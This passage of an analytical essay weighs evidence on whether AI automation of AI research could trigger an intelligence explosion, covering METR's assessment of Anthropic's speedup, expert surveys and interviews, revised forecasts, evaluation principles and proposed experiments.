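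Cotra describes a tenfold speedup as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely do ten times the work of one. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models.

The first two steps are easy to check. Suppose that algorithms and compute used to contribute equally to progress. If overall progress becomes S times as fast and compute grows as before, algorithms must improve 2S − 1 times as fast, and the uplift is (2S − 1)². The table applies these formulas to METR's estimates, assuming that AI caused the whole acceleration.

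| Overall progress compared with before | Progress in algorithms | Uplift after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 4.8 | 23 |

Squaring turns a modest uncertainty about the pace into a much larger one about the uplift. The result also depends on the assumption of equal contributions. Jared Kaplan has said that algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If they had always accounted for nearly all of it, the main estimate would imply an uplift of only 1.9², or about 3.6, before the third step. Extra compute for experiments would lower the implied uplift further, while a shortage of compute that labour couldn't make up for would raise it.

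The staff's figure of 12 is weak support because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But Cotra's central point holds for any estimate above 1. If AI has sped up overall progress, it has sped up the researchers by more, because progress also depends on things other than their work.

Kwa's calculation works in the opposite direction. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by only 1.8 times, and doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of 3.5. Kwa's figure covers only the effect of coding agents up to mid-2026, so it doesn't contradict a larger uplift in October. But a rise from 2.8 to 10 would be large for a few months, so the difference probably comes at least partly from the assumptions.

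### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress can double without the loop being strong enough to keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop in September, two months before METR's assessment. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the smallest increase in research effort per index point that would make AI progress speed up even with no growth in staff or compute:

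1. They set r, the returns to research effort, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been growing about threefold a year.
2. In Epoch's data, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more index point adds over 1/6.5 to research effort, or about 15%.

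To see how close current AI comes, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They used the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, although they think it is too high. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point (1.09 to the 16th power is about 4), well short of 15%.

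Even if Cotra is right about the tenfold uplift, the loop could still fall short of sustaining itself, because the threshold concerns total research effort, and labour is only part of that. Tenfold over 16 points is about 15% a point, which would seem to close the gap if labour were the only input. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a tenfold uplift multiplies research effort by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. That is only about 7.5% a point, and even less if Anthropic's models have gained further points since Opus 4.8. Anthropic's progress doubled while its staff and compute were also growing, whereas the threshold applies to a case in which they stop growing.

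However, the calibration depends on uncertain inputs. If r were 2, which is within the range of existing estimates, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and the 9% would already exceed it. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more as models improve, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

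Cotra goes further in the subtitle of her post, warning that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation holds only if the feedback loop stays strong enough as ideas get harder to find, and the doubling alone doesn't show that it will. Even so, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts within days of METR's assessment.

### When researchers judge AI's research

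METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks. AI has done much worse in tests of less clearly defined research. In a shadow evaluation, agents tackle a question that human researchers have already worked on, and those researchers judge the results. In the NeurIPS experiment that Salvaggio described, the researchers rejected the agents' attempts. Their papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have copied the answers.

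This is a better test of research than an automatically scored benchmark, because the authors know which results would be worth having. But they may undervalue approaches that differ from their own. A fairer version would mix the agents' attempts with other people's work and hide who did what.

In a similar test in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who argues that economic change will be slow, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

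These failures are compatible with a doubling of overall progress, because people can choose the questions and discard the bad ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. Consistent with this division of labour, Anthropic says that faster coding has made human review a bottleneck and that its staff now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Unless models' judgement improves, these limits should matter more as AI takes over the rest of the work. METR's finding of no obvious obstacles covers only the next year.

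### Data from interested companies

One objection is that most of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic ran the benchmarks, supplied the data and chose what to redact. METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest offering on record, when investors would welcome evidence that its product was improving twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access and free use of their models.

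But Anthropic also had reasons to report a lower figure. Its safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's choice of the lower wording suggests that it was not trying to exaggerate its progress.

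METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, again agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

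Many outside researchers had also expected less. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because they changed their minds, wishful thinking is a less likely explanation of the result.

These replies address the suspicion of dishonesty better than the possibility of error. An index that weights coding heavily could overstate a coding company's progress even if everyone reported the scores honestly. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is therefore an important check, and it suggests the industry has sped up less than Anthropic.

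Revenue may be a more objective measure, since customers have to pay for what they get. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate rises.

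## How expert opinion is distributed

Some forecasters changed their predicted dates within days of METR's assessment. The large surveys of AI experts were done before that assessment. They also differed in their questions and in the groups they covered, so nobody can combine them into a single measure of expert opinion.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The October 2023 survey received responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the respondents' combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2060. That survey covered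 only two conferences, but the paper's 2024 version notes that respondents from those two held much the same views as the full 2023 sample, so the change in sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

AI Impacts also asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Slightly more than half of those who answered gave the argument at least "about even" odds of being broadly correct, a category that started at 41%. The argument applies only if AI is already doing nearly all the research and development, so a respondent could accept it and still not expect such an acceleration this century.

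Small changes in wording moved the dates by decades. When AI Impacts asked about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2047. When it asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 69 years later, in 2116. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to AGI. Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. They were doubting that AGI could be reached without new methods, though people often quote the result as a vote against AGI itself. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect an intelligence explosion if they thought AI would help find new methods. It is also unclear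 what counted as a current approach, since reasoning models had been on sale for only a few months.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). In spring 2026 it asked them when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of three to four hours at that success rate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI had already reached three hours in April, the month the survey began.

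An earlier result from the same panel was easy to misread in summary. The Institute's report appeared to give a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the Institute changed the wording after criticism, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened, and their average answer was 23%. An expert who was certain of a 23–77 split would therefore expect most of the panel to say that a different scenario came closest.

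Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this how many expect an intelligence explosion, because even a small chance of catastrophe could be reason enough to slow down.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

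Surveys rarely show why people answer as they do. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) tried to find out by interviewing 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had worked at them previously. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

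Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, participants worried that regulators and institutions wouldn't keep up. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

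Participants in 16 of the interviews gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could produce plenty of ideas, but that the hard part would be telling which were good.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that improves itself. One expected that a model that is very good at coding would need only a little more work to become superhuman at AI research. The same researcher said that human time, now a major constraint, would stop being one once models could judge their own answers. The company researchers also had personal reasons for confidence. They had watched several generations of models improve, and a former company researcher recalled that the arguments against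 further progress at each stage "just turned out to be false". Their managers also encouraged them to discuss self-improvement at work.

Academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. A doctoral student argued that it is hard to train a model to produce revolutionary ideas because nobody can reliably recognise them in advance. A few research ideas matter enormously, but most are mediocre, and models tend to learn what is typical. Academics also described a culture shaped by decades of broken promises about AI, in which criticism earns respect. One said that people who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

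Not everyone fit this division. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe. A professor in China said that people there think such an explosion is at least years away, and that Chinese companies care more about applications.

The interviews show the reasons people give for their views, but the sample is too small and unusual to show how common those views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. They looked for people who had written about self-improvement or gone to workshops on related topics, and found ten through personal contacts and recommendations. This approach tends to miss people who consider the subject silly, since they seldom write papers about it. Field and colleagues did seek out dissenters, and say that they aren't claiming to measure any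 consensus. The interviews also took place before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies, so some participants may since have changed their minds.

### What 22 co-authors agreed on

The paper by Chan and colleagues in September 2026 is a different kind of evidence, because its 22 authors chose to sign the same text. Thirteen list a university, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek, and Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Richard Sutton. Four list an AI company: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Jack Clark and Korinek of Anthropic. Most of the others work at policy institutes, several of which study the risks of advanced AI.

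They agree on four main points:

- AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.
- This *could* cause an intelligence explosion. Gains in productivity haven't yet reached the necessary level but are probably approaching it.
- An explosion could bring great benefits early, but also extreme risks, including loss of control over AI and the erosion of checks on power.
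- Governments should urgently find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for one.

The paper gives no probability or date for an explosion, so an author who put the chance at 10% and another who put it at 80% could both have signed it. The list of names is good evidence that eminent researchers, inside and outside the companies, take the possibility seriously, but not that they consider it likely.

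### The forecasts revised in November 2026

The AI Futures Project does give dates for its forecasts. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was then their single most likely year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

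Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts since then have moved steadily earlier. The table also includes Sentinel, a group of forecasters who scan the news for signs of global catastrophe. Croxton (2026) reports the group's revision in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
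| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 (November 2026) |

The first row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) shortened the dates only slightly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the large change on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

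Their main reason was METR's assessment, which they interpret as AI making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They then projected the new data forward in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. When they adjusted their full model to match METR's figure, its median was February 2027.

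These results agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most depend on data from or about Anthropic. If METR's figure is too high, several of the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues also say they haven't worked out why their earlier model was so far off, which is a reason to be cautious about the repaired version.

Others who read the same assessment changed their views less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

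### Why experts differ

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at one job, whereas a machine that can do every job must also be able to nurse patients and lay bricks. Someone could expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2060 without contradicting themselves. Headlines often describe both forecasts as predictions of "superintelligence".

Access also matters, because company researchers use models before the public does, and that gap may widen. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer about AI that can speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it to themselves and only a fifth expected a public release. But lack of access can't fully explain outsiders' doubts. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Many outsiders had heard this but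 didn't believe it until METR, which had inside access, broadly confirmed it.

Sceptics have some reason to doubt the companies' claims, since the companies need investors, and sceptics told Field and colleagues that this encourages exaggeration. Academics face pressure in the other direction if talk of an explosion damages their reputations. But financial interest doesn't explain the forecasts with the earliest dates. The AI Futures Project, which sells no models and wants companies to pause, expects an automated researcher sooner than OpenAI's own target of March 2028. Field and colleagues also interviewed four former company researchers, who had seen the work from inside but no longer drew a salary from it. They were divided on whether the path was clear. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and some former employees still own shares.

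Selection affects who joins each group. Participants told Field and colleagues that people who strongly believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, some of the difference between the two groups existed before the companies hired them. Selection also affects who answers surveys. In a 2019 survey of 2,652 conference authors, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that respondents were more likely to be academics, and had less influential publication records, than non-respondents. Researchers have long known about the problem. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey for Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, Bostrom and Müller urged people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided.

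No single field covers the question. A machine learning researcher knows how experiments fail, an economist knows how returns diminish as an industry grows, and a superforecaster knows how often trends break. An intelligence explosion depends on all three. Someone who has published a paper on image recognition counts as an expert in the AI Impacts survey but may never have thought about returns to research effort.

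### How much weight a head count deserves

Past forecasts are a reason not to defer to the majority on dates. Todd reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of that year, but it had reached 94% by September.

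Across 18 months of forecasts, he finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The errors were largest for benchmarks and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the majority is not necessarily as wrong about research judgement or the economy.

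Counting expert opinions also can't settle whether an explosion will follow automation. Nobody has seen AI research run without people, so experts have no track record on this question that would show whose judgment is good. Experts who all rely on the same few estimates of r, or on the same assessment of one company, add little to each other's evidence. One new measurement of how much a shortage of compute hampers research would be more informative than another thousand opinions.

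The surveys show that informed people disagree widely about whether an intelligence explosion could happen, and anyone who is certain either way has to account for that disagreement. Many researchers, including some with no product to sell, think an explosion is possible. But technical doubts came up in 16 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, some of them from people who build the models.

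## Tests that would separate the positions

The five positions lead to different predictions, so new results could favour one over another. The view that machine intelligence is impossible has two rows in the table because some who hold it name things they think machines will never do, while Searle names none.

| Position | What it predicts that a rival does not | What would count against it | Could behaviour refute it? |
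|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: machines can't match what people do | Machines will keep failing where people rely on unstated know-how or where conditions keep changing | A machine that does unfamiliar jobs for months as reliably as a person | Yes |
| Impossible: programs can't understand (Searle) | Nothing about performance | No test result | **No** |
| Possible, but not with today's methods | Language models will stall on truly new problems, and another design will overtake them | A language model that learns a new job from experience, without the ingredient critics say it lacks | Yes |
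| Already here | Success on tests will carry over to ordinary work in many fields | Top scores alongside lasting failures on simple variations of the same tasks | Yes |
| Bottlenecks will hold the pace down | As AI takes over research, progress will speed up little unless compute, data or staff grow too | Progress that keeps speeding up with compute and staff held fixed | Yes |
| Heading for an explosion | After full automation, progress will keep speeding up without more chips or people | Fully automated research in which each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last | Yes, but perhaps too late |

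No behaviour could refute Searle's argument, because it assumes a room whose answers are already perfect. The same is true of the octopus argument if the octopus is never detected. Both arguments may be sound, but neither is a reason to expect less from AI.

Supporters of the other positions can make their claims untestable too. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can excuse every failure by saying that people also fail. A critic of today's methods can say after every success that the developers must have changed the method. Both need to say in advance which results would count against them.

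### Clever Hans and six principles

In 1904 admirers of a German horse called Clever Hans hailed him as the first thinking animal. He tapped out answers with his hoof and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could perform without the trainer, and an official study that year found his abilities genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans knew when to stop tapping from slight changes in the questioner's expression, which Pfungst himself couldn't hide even when he tried.

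More sums of the same kind would never have exposed this, because Hans would have got them right. Melanie Mitchell told the story at the 2025 NeurIPS conference as a warning to AI researchers, who often report a model's score and stop there. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles, borrowed largely from the study of babies and animals:

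1. Be aware of the human habit of seeing human traits everywhere. A monkey that appears to smile is terrified.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and design control experiments for the alternatives.
3. Vary the problems to see whether the ability survives.
4. Find out how the system reaches its answers.
5. Distinguish what a system can do from what a particular test lets it show. Young babies don't search for a hidden toy, but perhaps only because they can't yet coordinate the search.
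6. Study the failures, and publish disappointing results.

A dispute over an experiment with babies illustrates the second principle. In the 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all reached for the helper. Another team noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies' preference disappeared. The original team's lead author found faults in that experiment too. But when 37 laboratories repeated the 2007 study with many more babies, they found no significant preference.

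Mitchell and Martha Lewis applied the third principle to puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3 did about as well as people on such puzzles, or better. Mitchell and Lewis then shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse.

For the fourth, Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models, including o3, simplified ARC puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When a model's answer was right, its rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some models relied on the numbers that encoded the colours, and people never saw those numbers. By Legg and Hutter's definition, an unintended rule that works is as good as any other, but it is more likely to fail on the next puzzle.

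The fifth principle can count in a model's favour. When the group showed the puzzles as pictures, models sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the methods still apply. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Mitchell still considers the available measures of machine cognition inadequate.

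### What a good test would look like

To test whether a model can work out how an unfamiliar machine behaves, engineers could invent 50 simulated devices with levers, valves and lights after the model's training ends, and keep the designs private. The model and a group of people would get the same number of moves to learn each device.

Each device would come in the original version, one with the same mechanism but a new appearance, and one that looks the same but works differently. Someone who doesn't know the solutions would write the instructions, so that the wording can't give the model hints as the questioners' faces did to Hans. Before the final attempt, the model would have to predict what an untried lever does. A model that has only memorised a successful sequence of moves would have no basis for predicting this. Researchers with access to the weights could also edit the model's internal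 record of the device, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's location.

Both sides would record their predictions before the test. Sceptics might predict that a system's 85% success rate will fall below 40% when only the appearance of the problems changes, while their opponents might predict that it will stay above 75%. A result of 60% would contradict both predictions.

Vague predictions are much harder to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year" as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to evaluate.

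The shadow evaluations of AI research already meet several of these conditions. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. A second model, run in a different harness, failed in the same ways as the first. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and stopped with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

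Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The study's co-authors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their early ideas. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, both known sceptics about explosive progress, want people who disagree with them to join the core team for future tests.

### Experiments on self-improvement

The dispute about pace depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that more statistical analysis of existing data would add little, and they propose experiments instead.

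One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. Randomness matters because a company normally gives more compute to the people and ideas it thinks most promising, so their success doesn't show what the compute contributed. Suppose that 1% more compute yields ε% more research effort. With compute fixed and research fully automated, Ho and Whitfill show that an explosion requires

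(1 − ε) · r > 1,

if labour can partly make up for the missing compute. They put ε at about two thirds, based on compute's share of research spending. That turns their central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, into 0.4 to 0.6, so progress would slow down. If an experiment found an ε of only 0.15, all the central estimates would stay above 1.

Another proposal is to test the same improvements on models of several sizes. If small tests are poor guides to large models, the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model becomes more plausible. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests of its own, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This finding favours the bottleneck view, but the team could not run tests at the scale of today's largest models.

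Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from improvements in data. Researchers could train four models, one for each pairing of an old or new method with old or new data. If the new data produced most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely.

They admit that only a few organisations can afford full-scale experiments, and that the results could still be used in a flawed model. One reader replied that it would be better to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. That would help predict when full automation will arrive, whereas the experiments concern what would happen afterwards.

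### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes for a trial with human researchers. A company could vary the number of AI agents on a project and the compute they have for experiments, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The answers would indicate whether σ, the ease of replacing compute with labour, is below 1. Suppose managers expect 1.33 times the progress from doubling either input and twice the progress from doubling both. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 1.77, which is less than 2, so each input adds more when the other grows too, and σ is about ½ in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If doubling either input gave 1.41 times the progress, the product would be 2 and σ would be 1. Managers may guess badly, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

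Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report such data to the government and to outside auditors. To detect the start of an explosion, they suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI produces and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. They cite Anthropic's figures, according to which AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

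*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, proposes 14 measures and recommends using them in combination, because one measure alone can be hard to interpret. For example, a falling number of researchers may mean that AI has replaced them, but companies also lay people off for other reasons.

| Experiment or data | Proposed by | Disputed quantity |
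|---|---|---|
| Random compute budgets | Ho and Whitfill | How much research depends on compute (ε and σ) |
| The same improvements tested at several sizes | Ho and Whitfill | Whether experiments must grow with the largest models |
| Old and new methods with old and new data | Ho and Whitfill | How much software progress comes from data |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of algorithmic efficiency, needed to calculate r |
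| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Cunningham and colleagues; Chan and colleagues | Growth of research effort, also needed for r |
| A randomised trial of more and less capable models | Cunningham and colleagues | How much each gain in capability adds to research, now perhaps 9% a point against a threshold of 15% |
| AI's share of research contributions | Cunningham and colleagues; Chan and colleagues | How far automation has gone |
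| Researchers' time use, and what AI may do without approval | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | How much people still direct and check the work |

The most obvious gap is the compute that companies spend on running AI researchers, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no usable public data.

### Bets and forecasts between opponents

Gary Marcus has a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they made it. The terms, dated 30 December 2024, are in Marcus and Brundage, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

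- follow a new film, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
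- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. Each task may use roughly $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work, and a jointly chosen panel decides whether AI has succeeded. Brundage staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. Both will donate their stakes to charity whatever happens, so the outcome determines only who picks the charities.

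The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage is still open, with a year to go. Early forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. AI has since made obvious progress on unfamiliar games and on computer-checked proofs. But Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it has to complete at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, whose outcomes depend heavily on the judges. Both men agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. The bet wouldn't test LeCun's claim about the physical world, because they left out tasks that need a body.

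Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, have gone further than most opponents in stating what would prove them wrong. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years.

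Kapoor and the other signatories also agree that existing benchmarks will probably be saturated by 2028 and that AI will still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. These forecasts apply only until strong AGI arrives, so they can't show which side is right about whether it will arrive.

### When the evidence may come too late

The clearest evidence for an explosion would be AI research that keeps speeding up without people, but by then the explosion would be under way. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, while they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Companies also use their newest systems internally before releasing them. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled was published about a year after the speedup began. Chan and colleagues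 therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

Early signs are useful only if both sides take them seriously. Chan and colleagues look at AI's share of research contributions and at algorithmic efficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to track how much progress agents can make through tasks with checkable answers, and how quickly agents overcome their failures in open-ended research. They grant that AI progress could speed up dramatically if the obstacles to full automation prove easy to remove.

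Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore find it hard to dismiss the evidence if agents passed several shadow evaluations while algorithmic efficiency grew faster than staff and compute could explain. People who expect an explosion would have similar trouble if AI's share of research kept rising for a year or two but algorithmic efficiency grew no faster than before.
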